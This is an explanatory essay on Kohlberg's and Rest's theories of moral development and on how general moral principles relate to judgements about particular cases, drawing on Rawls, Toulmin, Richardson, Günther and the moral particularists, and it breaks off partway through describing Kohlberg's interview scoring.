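# Kohlbergian and Neo-Kohlbergian Moral Development: How Abstract Principles Connect to Judgement in Particular Cases

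## Kohlberg's stages and Rest's revision of them

Moral development is the branch of psychology that studies how people's thinking about right and wrong changes as they grow up. Its best-known theory comes from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987). He interviewed boys about moral dilemmas for his 1958 doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago and continued the work, mostly at Harvard, until his death. Kohlberg held that moral reasoning passes through six stages in a fixed order, and that people reason about all moral questions from the stage they have reached. James Rest (1941–1999), a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, and his colleagues developed a version they called neo-Kohlbergian, which kept the general direction of this development but dropped many of the theory's other claims.

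The disagreement bears on the old question of whether people who adopt more general principles also get better at applying them to particular cases. If Kohlberg was right, a single stage underlies all of a person's moral reasoning, so their principles should shape their judgement in much the same way in every case. In Rest's view, the same person can reason from general principles in one case and from simpler considerations in the next.

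Kohlberg started from the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who in 1932 described two kinds of moral thinking in children. Younger children take rules as fixed by authority and judge by the damage done, so they think a boy who breaks fifteen cups while helping his mother is worse than a boy who breaks one while stealing cookies. From about ten or eleven, children look at intentions and treat rules as agreements that people can change. Kohlberg suspected that development continued well past that age, and interviewed boys of ten, thirteen and sixteen. The small core sample had 72 boys according to Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, and 84 according to Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*.

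### The Heinz dilemma

In the interview Kohlberg told a story, asked what the person in it should do, and then kept asking why. In his most famous story, a man called Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer, and a druggist in the same town has discovered the one drug that might save her. The druggist pays $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz can borrow only about $1,000. He asks the druggist to sell the drug for less or let him pay later, but the druggist refuses, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals it. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have done that.

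Kohlberg did not score the yes or no. He scored the reasons, and sorted them into six stages at three levels. Kohlberg (1971), in *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, defined the levels by what a person appeals to. At the preconventional level it is punishment, reward and the exchange of favours. At the conventional level the expectations of family, group or nation count in their own right. At the postconventional level people look for principles that would be valid whoever happened to hold them. Crain's textbook chapter collects typical answers, which run roughly like this:

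| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A reason about Heinz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preconventional | 1. Punishment and obedience | Obeying those in power | He should not steal, because he will get punished |
| Preconventional | 2. Instrumental exchange | Serving one's own needs, and other people's as part of a deal | He might steal it if he needs someone at home to look after the children |
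| Conventional | 3. Good relationships | Having good motives and living up to what others expect | He was right to steal, because a good husband would want to save her |
| Conventional | 4. Law and order | Doing one's duty and keeping society going | He should not steal, because there would be chaos if everyone made his own rules |
| Postconventional | 5. Social contract | Respecting basic rights, and laws that people can change by agreement | He was right to steal, because her right to live comes before property |
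| Postconventional | 6. Universal principles | Following principles that anyone could accept from any position | He was right to steal, because even the druggist would agree if he might turn out to be the wife |

The stages are defined by how people reason, not by the verdicts in the last column. Crain gives the example of a Stage 1 child who thinks Heinz may take the drug because he asked first and didn't steal anything big, so he won't get punished. This is the opposite of the usual Stage 1 verdict, but the child still considers only what the authorities will allow. People at different stages can also give the same answer. A small child and an adult may both object that stealing is against the law, but the child can add only that people go to jail for it, while the adult can explain what laws are for. Appealing to a "right to life" doesn't establish a person's stage either. Crain notes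 that people at Stage 4 often use the phrase, but they base the right on the authority of their religion or society, and would presumably put property first if their group did.

This separation of form from content let Kohlberg apply his stages in other cultures. He asked boys in a Taiwanese village whether a man should steal food for his starving wife. Many said yes, because if she died he would have to pay for the funeral. Among the nearby aboriginal Atayal, funerals cost less, and boys said the man needed his wife to cook for him. Kohlberg scored both answers as Stage 2.

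### What Kohlberg claimed for the stages

Kohlberg made three claims about his six stages that distinguish them from a mere typology. First, he held that each stage is a structured whole, so a person's reasons on every moral issue come from one stage, or from two neighbouring stages during a transition. Second, he held that everyone goes through the stages in the same order without skipping any, though at different speeds, and that many people stop early. Third, he thought that each stage replaces the one below by absorbing it. At Stage 1, for example, a child confuses the worth of a life with the worth of a person's belongings. At Stage 2 the child distinguishes the two, and stealing property to save a life begins to make sense. People can still understand the reasoning of lower stages, but they find it less convincing. In experiments that Kohlberg ran with Rest and Elliot Turiel, children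 and adolescents preferred reasoning at the highest stage they could understand, which was often one above their own.

Kohlberg illustrated the order of the stages with two boys whose views on the value of life he had followed for years. At ten, Tommy thought it better to save many unimportant people than one important one, because the many would own more furniture between them. At thirteen, asked whether a doctor should end the life of a dying woman in pain, he said her husband wouldn't want it, since a new wife is "not really the same". At sixteen, he said a family becomes far more attached to a human being than to a dog. Kohlberg scored these answers as Stages 1, 2 and 3. He used the other boy, Richard, to illustrate the remaining stages. At sixteen, Richard said life was sacred because God gave it. At twenty, he said everyone had equal rights as a human being, and at twenty-four, that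 human life took precedence over any other moral or legal value.

These hand-picked cases bear only on the order of the stages, since both boys are talking about a single topic. The claim that a stage is a structured whole depends on whether Tommy at thirteen would also have sounded like Stage 2 on promises or on obeying the law. Kohlberg himself said that about half of most people's thinking falls at a single stage, whatever the dilemma. That is weak support for a "whole", although it would be stronger if most of the other half lay just one stage up or down.

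In the same talk, Kohlberg also described college students who reasoned at Stage 2, most of whom had been at the conventional level in high school. He attributed this to a period of confusion, and said that the middle-class students among them all grew out of it and became principled adults. On a plain reading, though, they had gone backwards. The strict version of the theory, as Sonnert and Commons (1994) state it in *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, allows reasoning to move only up, barring mental illness, loss of mental capacity and errors in the test.

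Snarey and Samuelson, who are sympathetic to Kohlberg, judge that later reviews of the research support his claims that the stages are structured wholes and that people move through them in a fixed order. Critics cite data in which most people score at two neighbouring stages and sometimes at three.

### Why Stage 6 came to depend on Rawls

Kohlberg believed that later stages of moral thinking are better than earlier ones, which takes more to establish than showing that one follows another. Roughly, he thought each stage resolves conflicting claims more adequately than the last, so he needed an account of a fully fair resolution. In 1971 his examples of Stage 6 principles were the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative, the demand to act only on rules that one could want everyone to follow. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, published the same year, gave him a more exact account.

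Rawls, a political philosopher, asked his readers to imagine people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". None of them knows what place they will have in that society, so they can't choose rules to favour themselves, and Rawls argued that whatever they would agree on is just. Kohlberg turned this into a procedure that one person can carry out alone, which he called ideal reversibility, or "moral musical chairs". The person imagines being in each position in turn and keeps only the claims that still seem right from all of them. Crain applies this to the Heinz dilemma. If the druggist didn't know whether he would end up as the druggist, the husband or the dying woman, he would not risk being the woman in a world that puts property above life, so he would agree that she must have the drug. This result follows only if the wife counts for as much as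 the two men, which the procedure assumes and cannot prove.

Stage 6 made Kohlberg's theory of how people develop a theory of what is right as well, and this lost him support among philosophers. According to Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, many of them objected to his reading of Rawls and thought the theory too partisan to be credible. It did seem suspicious that moral development would confirm Kant's ethics and refute utilitarianism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* grants much of this but fairly replies that few of the critics measured the stages against a rival standard to see whether their order would change. For some forms of utilitarianism, it probably wouldn't.

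In practice, Kohlberg and his colleagues found hardly anyone who reasoned consistently at Stage 6. Kohlberg also came to think that his dilemmas could not separate Stage 6 from Stage 5. So he took Stage 6 out of the scoring manual, called it a "theoretical stage", and scored all postconventional answers as Stage 5. Under those rules, Richard's answer at twenty-four would count as Stage 5 at most.

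Even Stage 5 was rare, both in the United States and elsewhere. Rest's group thought this especially serious because Kohlberg had defined the whole sequence by reference to its highest stages. They put the shortage down partly to the interview, because an interviewer can credit people only with reasoning that they can produce and defend aloud. Someone who could not compose an argument from the social contract might still recognise a good one. This explanation is plausible, but it is also plausible that few people think this way, and the shortage of Stage 5 answers in interviews is consistent with both explanations.

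### Where Rest departed from Kohlberg

Like Kohlberg, Rest and his colleagues began with cognition, thought that people work out ideas like duty and rights for themselves, and regarded the move from conventional to postconventional thinking as an advance. But they replaced his stages with schemas, psychologists' term for general knowledge structures in long-term memory. People form schemas as they notice similarities between their experiences. When a new situation resembles earlier ones, it activates the schema, which the person uses to decide what matters and to fill in missing information.

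The biggest change Rest's group made was to how they described development. Kohlberg pictured a staircase, with each person standing on one step or moving to the next. Rest pictured a shifting distribution, in which people have several ways of thinking available at any time and over the years use the simpler ones less and the more complex ones more. In 1979 he had proposed a "layer cake", in which earlier stages remain underneath later ones and people still use them where the situation suits. The developmental psychologist Robert Siegler later described children's thinking in general as a series of overlapping waves, and Rest's group adopted that picture. If someone argues from human rights about Heinz but from personal advantage about a broken promise, Kohlberg's model treats this as an anomaly because the two answers are several steps apart, whereas Rest considered such mixtures ordinary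 and wanted to measure how much of each kind of thinking a person uses.

The looser model is harder to refute, because almost any set of answers fits some mixture. Rest and colleagues asked how anyone could show that these particular schemas are at work if everyone uses a mix of them. They therefore looked for further effects, such as whether people with one dominant schema find decisions easier.

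Rest's schemas are also more concrete than Kohlberg's stages. Kohlberg spent his last decade on a scoring system meant to separate the form of a person's reasoning from its content. The system had four layers of sorting, and by the end it treated even "law and order" as a mix of form and content. Rest's group kept institutions in their schemas, which are ideas about the moral basis of laws, roles and authorities. These schemas are still more abstract than the everyday schemas of social psychology, such as the idea of a cowboy, which fits both Roy Rogers and Hopalong Cassidy.

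Rest and his colleagues also claimed less about what a test can measure. Piaget had explained the growth of intelligence by the acquisition of logical operations, and Kohlberg looked for matching "justice operations" underlying people's answers to the Heinz dilemma. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) did not claim to measure mental operations. They argued that people can report the products of their thinking but not the process behind them, and that people's explanations of their own judgements are often reconstructed afterwards.

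If so, a spoken justification no longer deserves special weight as evidence. Rest's group pointed out that experts often cannot explain how they solve problems in their own field. They also cited an experiment by Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, who flashed irregular polygons at people too quickly for them to notice. The viewers later preferred those polygons to new ones and couldn't say why. The experiment shows that hidden influences on judgement exist, but not how much they affect moral judgements, such as weighing a theft against a life. More pointedly, Rest's group observed that interviewees tend to sound like the interviewer's theory. Kohlberg's sounded like Rawls, and those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. Rest therefore relied on tacit recognition, which is easier than recall, just as it is easier to pick a ten-year-old telephone number out of a list of five than to remember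 it unaided. In his questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test (DIT), people rate and rank ready-made fragments of argument about a dilemma.

Finally, Rest's group departed from Kohlberg on culture. Kohlberg wanted his stages to be universal because he saw universality as the defence against relativism. If morality is whatever a group accepts, a Nazi officer can say that he followed his group's norms. Kohlberg had reported similar age trends among boys in American, Taiwanese and Mexican cities and in villages in Turkey and Yucatan, though these trends describe groups, not how any individual boy developed. Snarey and Samuelson conclude that the first four stages appear in virtually all cultural groups, and that principled reasoning appears to some degree in all complex societies with developed education, in more varied forms than Kohlberg's manual covered. Rest's group treated the extent of the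 similarity as an empirical question and did not think it mattered much morally. A community can build its morality from its own cases and institutions, and its members can still argue over it and find faults in it.

### The three schemas

The Personal Interests schema combines Kohlberg's Stages 2 and 3. People who use it ask what each person in the story stands to gain or lose, including themselves and those they love. An example is the argument that Heinz should steal the drug because he is fond of his wife. Rest's group merged the stages because their data did not separate them. They left open whether younger children keep the two apart, since the DIT requires a twelve-year-old's reading level. Stage 1 has no counterpart among the schemas.

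Adolescents make what Rest and colleagues call the "discovery of society", the realisation that institutions, roles and rules connect people who will never meet. The Maintaining Norms schema, which derives from Stage 4, is usually their first answer to how strangers can cooperate. People who reason this way think that a society needs norms, that the norms must cover everybody and apply to everybody alike, that each person obeys in the expectation that others will, and that people owe obedience to those in authority out of respect for the system. They think a law is reason enough to do what it requires. Rest's group considered this way of reasoning a real achievement, and also thought it explained the special zeal of some defenders of the established order. The schema offers little help to someone who suspects that the law itself is unfair.

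The Postconventional schema replaces Stages 5 and 6. It has four elements:

- Primacy of moral criteria. Laws and customs are arrangements that people could have made differently, and they bind only as far as they serve a moral purpose.
- Appeal to an ideal. The person has some positive idea of how people should live together, such as the greatest good for all or guaranteed minimum rights. Rejecting the existing order, as the hippies did, is not enough.
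- Shareable ideals. The person can justify the ideal to those it affects and will listen to their criticism. An intuition or revelation that nobody may question does not qualify.
- Full reciprocity. Applying the same law to everyone is not sufficient, because the law may itself favour some people at the expense of others.

Rest's group deliberately made this definition looser and, in their words, "more tepid" than Kohlberg's. Rawls fits it, and so do the libertarian Robert Nozick and the communitarian Michael Walzer. Both left-wing and right-wing views can be conventional or postconventional. The definition excludes emotivists, who think moral statements merely express approval or disapproval, and Nietzsche, who regarded cooperation as a trick of the weak. It also excludes religious ethics that put God's will beyond scrutiny. The old complaint about partisanship still partly applies here,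 because believers who hold such an ethic rank as less developed by definition.

The postconventional category is broad enough to include both Rawls and Nozick, who disagree about whether a state may tax the rich to help the poor. Knowing that someone reasons postconventionally is therefore not enough to predict their view of such a tax. Rest and colleagues accepted that people may not be able to deduce the answer to a specific problem from such general principles, and looked to "intermediate concepts", such as informed consent, to connect the two.

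### Macromorality and micromorality

All this concerns cooperation across a whole society through formal institutions, rules and roles, which Rest's group called macromorality. Micromorality concerns face-to-face dealings, such as being courteous, remembering birthdays, turning up on time and looking after one's friends. The two call for nearly opposite qualities, such as impartiality in a judge and loyalty in a friend. Two people can have both kinds of relationship at once, as when George and Mary are teacher and student but also know each other personally. The Heinz dilemma involves both a marriage and a law against theft, and people who answer it from the Personal Interests schema respond as if it involved only the marriage.

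Rest and colleagues conceded that Kohlberg's theory does not deal with many questions of micromorality, and thought this caused much of the dissatisfaction with it. They defended its narrower focus by arguing that the questions it does address are important. Disputes over abortion, free speech or religion in schools divide whole countries, and Rest and colleagues believed that many of these disputes stem from the gap between conventional and postconventional thinking.

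The restriction also protects their theory from some evidence. A person might reason postconventionally about civil disobedience and be thoughtless or unreliable at home, and this would not count against Rest's account. Kohlberg's structured whole, by contrast, covered moral issues in general, so a person who reasons one way about the law and another way about friends is evidence against his theory, at least as it stood before his later writings, where he accepted that its scope was limited.

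## How principles and judgements about cases could develop together

Someone who reasons postconventionally still has to decide what to do about a particular theft or patient, and two people with the same principles may differ a good deal in how well they judge such cases. The co-development claim is that people apply their principles better as the principles improve, and improve their principles by applying them to cases. On a simpler, older view, people first acquire a correct principle and then work out what follows from it.

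### Did Kohlberg reason from the top down?

Rest and colleagues describe the older picture as the common view of moral philosophy in the 1960s and 1970s. Philosophers looked for one foundational principle, such as the greatest good for the greatest number, and expected to deduce the solution to every moral problem from it. Critics placed Kohlberg in this tradition. On their reading, a person at Stage 6 resolves the Heinz dilemma simply by applying the procedure of ideal reversibility.

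In a 1971 talk, Kohlberg said, "There are exceptions to rules, then, but not exceptions to principles." "Do not steal" is a rule, and people may break it to save a life. Justice, which he understood as treating everyone's claims impartially, is a principle, and it determines which rule may be broken. He also expected Stage 6, the highest stage, to resolve cases that Stage 5 left open. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Kohlberg thought Stage 5 reasoning gave no clear answer here, because both the volunteer and the apparent victim had agreed to take part. He thought it was clear at Stage 6 that the experimenter had no right to ask volunteers to give the shocks. He reported that 75% of the Stage 6 participants refused or quit, compared with 13% of the other participants.

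His other examples are harder to explain as deduction. When students at Berkeley occupied the administration building in the name of free political communication, Kohlberg thought the case for joining them was clear-cut at Stage 6. He thought a sit-in against Dow Chemical would probably have been wrong by the same sense of justice, because those protesters were not resisting an unjust rule and were depriving other people of their rights. He reached opposite verdicts from one principle entirely because he described the two situations differently, and he could not have derived those descriptions from the principle.

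Boyd, a philosopher who had worked with Kohlberg on the description of Stage 6, rejected the top-down reading in *The Character of Moral Development* (1989). He argued that principles do not dictate a unique answer to each problem. People use them to compare acts that fall under different and often conflicting rules. A person who is consistent in this way considers every relevant point of view each time, but may reach different answers. Boyd also quoted a late account of Stage 6, by Kohlberg and others, in which the person has to coordinate benevolence and justice, two attitudes that conflict with each other. This account does not reduce Stage 6 to a single formula, but it reflects views Kohlberg had revised after years of criticism, and the critics' reading fits his 1971 talk better.

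Even in 1971, though, Kohlberg did not think that people *acquired* principles from the top down. His teaching method began by confronting students with conflicts that their existing principles could not resolve. They then argued about these conflicts with classmates one stage ahead of them, while the teacher supported and clarified the more advanced arguments. Over four months, 35% of the students moved up a stage, compared with 5% in control groups. The students met hard cases and better arguments together, so the result doesn't show which caused the change. But Kohlberg's position does show that a person can believe that people learn their principles from cases and still believe that principles justify verdicts about cases. The co-development claim is about learning, so it is separate from the critics' objection, which is about justification.

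### Agreement on cases without agreement on principles

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin came to doubt the top-down picture in the mid-1970s, while working with a US National Commission on the ethics of research with human subjects. Congress had asked its eleven members to decide, among other things, when young children and prisoners could take part in publicly funded experiments. Five members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. Toulmin (1982) reports in *Equity and Principles* that the commissioners came close to agreement in almost every case, even on detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. Many onlookers had expected them to disagree. He found that their differences emerged afterwards, when they explained why they agreed, with the Catholics appealing to Catholic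 principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

Toulmin noticed that the commissioners were more certain of their shared judgements, for example about consent procedures for research on five-year-olds, than of the principles that supposedly justified them. He began to suspect that the principles instead served to connect each member's moral judgements with their other beliefs.

The commissioners' agreement alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because each might have deduced the same answer from a different principle. Most ethical systems forbid experimenting on a child without anybody's permission. The point about certainty is stronger, because someone whose only ground for a judgement was a principle would have little reason to be surer of the judgement than of the principle.

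The commissioners also agreed on some principles. The National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse* points to the Commission's Belmont Report, which set out general principles for research: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. A Catholic and a humanist can both accept these for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements". In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that people are "more easily brought to agree in their intermediate principles" than in their first ones. On this view, the Commission's experience is as much evidence for relying on intermediate principles as for relying on cases.

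Michael Walzer made a historical version of the argument. As Rest and colleagues summarise him, ancient Athens and the medieval Jewish communities of Europe faced different problems, provided different services to different people and raised money in different ways. Each community built up its morality by agreeing how to fulfil its ideals in its own circumstances. But a child born into such a community may learn that morality as a finished set of principles, so we can't tell from Walzer's history whether individuals start from cases.

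Toulmin's history of Roman law has the same limitation, but it also explains why people want rules. He writes that the Roman pontiffs settled disputes for about three hundred years without citing any rule. This worked because Rome was small, its people shared traditional ideas about fairness, and they trusted the pontiffs. Rules came in as the city grew. Newer judges were less trusted and had to show that they ruled consistently, and law schools found rules easier to teach than discretion. Toulmin wanted modern societies to restore some of that discretion. But Rest's macromorality is about cooperation between strangers, and on Toulmin's own account, judging cases without rules works worst among strangers.

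### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Rawls described a method, reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises principles and judgements about cases in light of each other. The person starts from considered judgements, which are made calmly and impartially, such as the judgement that slavery is unjust. They then look for principles that would account for these judgements and check what else the principles imply. If an implication seems wrong, they must revise either the principle or the judgement. They continue until the principles and judgements agree, and start again when a new case creates a conflict.

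Rawls applied the method to his own veil of ignorance. He defended the veil partly by arguing that people behind it would choose principles that match our firmest judgements about justice, and he was prepared to change his description of the choice if the principles didn't match. Kohlberg adopted the veil as a procedure for deciding dilemmas. If Rawls was right, the procedure is justified partly by the kind of judgement that Kohlberg wanted it to produce.

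The method has been influential in medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp uses it to defend the principles of autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Beauchamp lets the starting judgements be of any generality, so judgements about cases can support principles and vice versa. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024), objects that a Kantian could then count the categorical imperative among the considered judgements. He also points out that a judgement is supposed to apply to all relevantly similar cases, but Beauchamp does not explain how to tell which similarities are relevant. This second objection matters more for moral development, because someone who knows that Heinz was right to steal the drug has learned little until they know which other thefts are relevantly similar.

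Reflective equilibrium is also advice about how people should revise their views. In practice, people might instead keep their principles and explain away awkward cases, or keep their verdicts and pick principles to fit. Their principles and judgements could then come to agree without either improving.

### Two accounts of applying a principle

In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a more exact account of what happens to a principle when someone uses it. He thought principles such as "respect autonomy" were too general for people to deduce much from them. When two principles conflict, people often say that they weigh one against the other, and Richardson considered this arbitrary. He suggested that people can instead *specify* a principle by adding clauses about what, where, when, why, how, by whom or to whom. As Furlan sets out the definition, one norm specifies another under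 three conditions:

- Everything that satisfies the new norm also satisfies the old one, when both are read as absolute.
- The new norm adds clauses of substance, and does not merely rearrange the old one's logic or make an exception to it.
- The added clauses are relevant to the old norm.

For example, people can specify respect for autonomy as following the advance directives of patients who are no longer competent to decide. Specification can also remove some conflicts. If a patient refuses a treatment that would help, autonomy and beneficence seem to require opposite things. A doctor might add a clause about competence to the principle of autonomy, and a clause about the size and certainty of the benefit to the principle of beneficence. If the two principles no longer conflict, the doctor can see from them what to do.

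Furlan thinks Richardson contradicts himself by requiring a specification to both respect the old norm's content and change it. This seems too harsh. Every act that follows the directive still respects autonomy, so the old norm survives in that sense. The specification changes which acts the doctor regards as required.

A more serious problem is that the three conditions do not determine which principle to narrow. A doctor who cares most about health and one who cares most about choice could both specify correctly and reach opposite answers. The bioethicist Robert Veatch suspects that people who specify are ranking their principles without saying so. *Specifying Specification* draws on legal theory to argue that the method, once fully spelled out, looks much like what lawyers call deduction. Richardson's account therefore describes well what a principle looks like after a case has changed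 it, but does not explain much of the judgement that led to the change.

In *The Sense of Appropriateness* (1988), the German legal philosopher Klaus Günther distinguished between justifying a norm and deciding when to apply it. To justify a norm, people ask whether everyone affected could accept the consequences if everybody followed it in foreseeable circumstances. But nobody can foresee every circumstance, so a justified norm may still be the wrong one to act on in a particular case. To apply a norm, people consider all the relevant features of the situation and ask which of several valid norms is appropriate to it. The norms they set aside remain valid. Jürgen Habermas, who had used Kohlberg's stages in his own moral theory, adopted the distinction in the essays published in English as *Justification and Application* (1993).

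Toulmin recounts the case of a disabled young woman who could not cover her rent and food from her Social Security payments, so she ran a telephone answering service from her bed. When the local office found out, it cut her payments and ordered her to return some of the money. She later killed herself, and a television reporter commented that there should be a rule to prevent such things. Lowering benefits as earnings rise is easy to justify in general, and specification would supply roughly the further rule the reporter wanted. Toulmin observed that the reporter had not thought of letting the office bend the existing rule. Günther's distinction allows for this, since officials can judge a rule inappropriate to a case without giving it up.

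These two accounts suggest different patterns of development. If people apply principles by specifying them, each hard case slightly changes the person's principle, so principles and application change together almost by definition. On Günther's account, people can get better at seeing what matters in a situation while their norms stay the same, and someone with excellent norms may be bad at judging when to use them. However, Günther was distinguishing two kinds of argument, and people might use a single ability for both.

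### Can people judge well without principles?

Moral particularists doubt that good judgement needs principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes the bold claim that there are no defensible moral principles from a more cautious version, which allows that some may exist but denies that sound moral thinking depends on them. On this version, principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

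Jonathan Dancy developed the main argument, which is that a consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another. The fact that someone will enjoy something is usually a reason to do it, but if the enjoyment comes from watching another person suffer, it makes the act worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds that exceptions to principles are common and often have exceptions of their own. John McDowell made a related point about concepts such as kindness. Someone who did not understand kindness could not use a list of kind acts, described in purely non-moral terms, to recognise the next one, whereas people who understand kindness easily recognise new kind acts.

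Furlan sympathises with the particularists, but he grants that a sufficiently detailed principle could include the conditions under which a reason changes direction if there are finitely many of them, which he doubts. Richardson gives a more useful reply in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Reasoning* (2003). He argues that whether moral truths rest on principles is a separate question from whether people reason better with principles. People can't deduce much from "one should normally help those in dire need", but it can still direct their attention.

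Principles also help when experience is not enough to judge a case. Richardson asks whether a contract for surrogate motherhood is more like hiring a babysitter or more like paying a prostitute. To settle this, a person needs some view about which likeness matters, not just a closer look at the contract. Such a view is already the beginning of a principle.

Comparing cases without any such view can go wrong. In a well-known example from the philosopher James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another finds his cousin unconscious in the running water and lets him drown for the same reason. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels took this to undermine the general distinction between killing and letting die. Shelly Kagan answered that a feature may make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. Particularists can welcome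 this reply, but it is also a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from cases alone, because we can't tell from one pair how the features will interact in the next.

Dancy holds that nobody can predict from earlier cases how a reason will count in a new one. Taken strictly, this makes it hard to see how practice could improve anyone's judgement. Particularists can reply, following Wittgenstein, that people acquire skills that no rule they could state fully captures, much as a pupil who has seen 2, 4, 6 and 8 knows how to go on. They may be right, in which case some people should become very good at judging cases without any matching progress in their principles.

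### Three levels and one broken file

Rest's group tried to fit general and particular thinking into one psychological model with three levels. Schemas are the most general level and concern the moral basis of a whole society. Codes are the most specific level and consist of rules that a profession or an institution lays down. Intermediate concepts, such as informed consent, due process and confidentiality, give more guidance than schemas and cover more situations than codes. Rest and colleagues thought that people use these concepts when they face moral dilemmas in their own lives, and noted that courses in professional ethics often teach them.

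Suppose a dentist is cleaning out the root of a tooth when the tip of her steel file breaks off inside it. Removing the tip would weaken the tooth, so she seals the root with the metal in place. The metal will probably never cause trouble. The patient signed a consent form that morning, hasn't noticed the break and doesn't ask about anything. Should she tell him?

Suppose a dentist's professional code requires her to explain a treatment, its risks and the alternatives before she begins. She did that, and the code does not cover what she should do afterwards. If she reasons from the Maintaining Norms schema, she may stop there. From the Personal Interests schema, she may worry about a complaint or about upsetting someone she likes. From the Postconventional schema, she asks what the rule is for and decides that it protects people's right to control what happens to their own bodies.

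At first this does not help her, because she has always understood informed consent as permission, and the patient has nothing left to permit. Yet she feels sure that he ought to know. The patient might want to see a specialist now, and if the tooth hurts in five years, his next dentist will need to know about the metal. So she refines her principle: because patients have a right to control what happens to their bodies, dentists owe them the facts they need for their decisions, after treatment as well as before it. In Richardson's terms, she has added clauses about what dentists owe patients and when they owe it. The intermediate concept, informed consent, has changed most. She used to think it meant just that patients had signed a form, and now she thinks it means that they can make their own decisions.

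She then tries the refined principle on other cases. It doesn't require her to mention that she dropped an instrument and picked up a clean one, because no decision depends on that. But it does count against her habit of writing "watch" in the notes when an X-ray shows a faint shadow and telling the patient nothing until the next visit. She had never seen anything wrong with this. Now she thinks that patients might want to come back sooner, so she starts telling them. Her judgement about the file led her to refine her principle, which has now led her to change her judgement about the shadows.

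A nervous patient then asks her to spare him the details of anything he doesn't have to act on. If she tells him everything anyway, she overrides one of his decisions to protect his right to decide. She adds to her principle that patients may decline information as long as they understand roughly what they are declining, though another difficult case may lead her to revise it again.

A defender of the top-down picture could say that her principle covered the broken file all along and that she had misunderstood the principle. A particularist could say that she saw what to do and found the principle afterwards. The example is consistent with both descriptions. It shows that mutual correction makes sense, but evidence is needed to tell whether people actually learn this way.

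### Four hypotheses and what they predict

Principles and judgements about cases could develop in four simple ways. People might judge cases better because their principles have improved. They might reach better principles by generalising from what they have learned about cases. Each might improve the other, which is the co-development claim. Or the two might be separate skills that happen to grow over the same years.

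| Hypothesis | Order of change | Effect of teaching | Combination that should be rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principles drive application | Principles improve first | Teaching principles improves judgement on new cases, but practice on cases does not improve principles | Good judgement with undeveloped principles |
| Cases drive principles | Judgement about cases improves first | Practice on cases improves principles, but teaching principles alone does little for judgement | Developed principles with poor judgement |
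| Each drives the other | Gains in either one lead to later gains in the other | Teaching either one improves both | Either mismatch, if it lasts |
| Separate skills | No fixed order | Teaching one does not affect the other | Neither |

A correlation between the two abilities fits all four. Under the first three, people with better principles should tend to judge cases better, whichever way the influence runs. The fourth predicts the same tendency if something else improves both skills. Education may do this, since Rest and colleagues found that DIT scores rise strongly with it. Suppose education correlates at 0.6 with a measure of principles and at 0.6 with a measure of case judgement, and nothing else connects them. The measures will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, although neither skill affects the other. A low correlation would not settle the matter either, since unreliable tests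 also produce one.

The pattern of mismatches is more informative. If many people combined developed principles with poor judgement about cases, and hardly anyone combined good judgement with undeveloped principles, that would count against the idea that principles develop through judging cases. But this comparison requires comparable scales for the two abilities, and it is not obvious what score on a test about dentistry would match a given score on a test about the Heinz dilemma.

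Following the same people over time helps show whether principles or case judgement changes first, but it doesn't prove causation. Education might improve principles quickly and case judgement slowly, which would make it look as if the principles were driving the judgement. Experiments that train one skill and test both on unfamiliar material give better evidence, but it is difficult to train only one. A teacher can hardly explain informed consent without an example, and students who practise on cases will ask why their answers were wrong. Kohlberg's discussion classes also mixed cases with principles, so even a clear gain from such a class is compatible with the first three hypotheses.

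## What long-term interviews show about consistency

Kohlberg first interviewed 84 boys in the 1950s. Over 20 years, his team interviewed 58 of them again about every four years, up to six times in all. He and Anne Colby, a colleague at Harvard, published the main results with others in *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983). The analysis leaves out the other 26 boys, and we don't know whether they reasoned as consistently as those who stayed in the study.

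The study can test the co-development claim only indirectly, because it did not separately measure how well the boys judged particular cases. It can test whether a person uses the same kind of reasoning in different cases, which Kohlberg's version of the claim requires.

### From an answer to a stage

Each dilemma in Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview sets two issues against each other. In the Heinz dilemma they are life and law, and the other stories bring in conscience, punishment, contract and authority. Suppose a boy says that Heinz should not steal the drug, because there would be chaos if people took whatever they needed. A rater scores this in five steps:

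1. Issue. The boy is against stealing, so the rater files the answer under law and not under life.
2. Norm. This is the value the boy appeals to. Here it is law again, though another boy might appeal to conscience.
3. Element. This is the boy's reason for caring about the value. He mentions what would happen to everybody, which the manual calls "good (bad) group consequences". Other elements include avoiding punishment, keeping a good reputation and serving human dignity.
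4. Criterion judgement. The manual contains more than 500 model judgements, with examples and detailed criteria for a match. The rater looks for one with the same issue, norm and element.
5. Stage. The answer gets the stage of the model judgement it matches.

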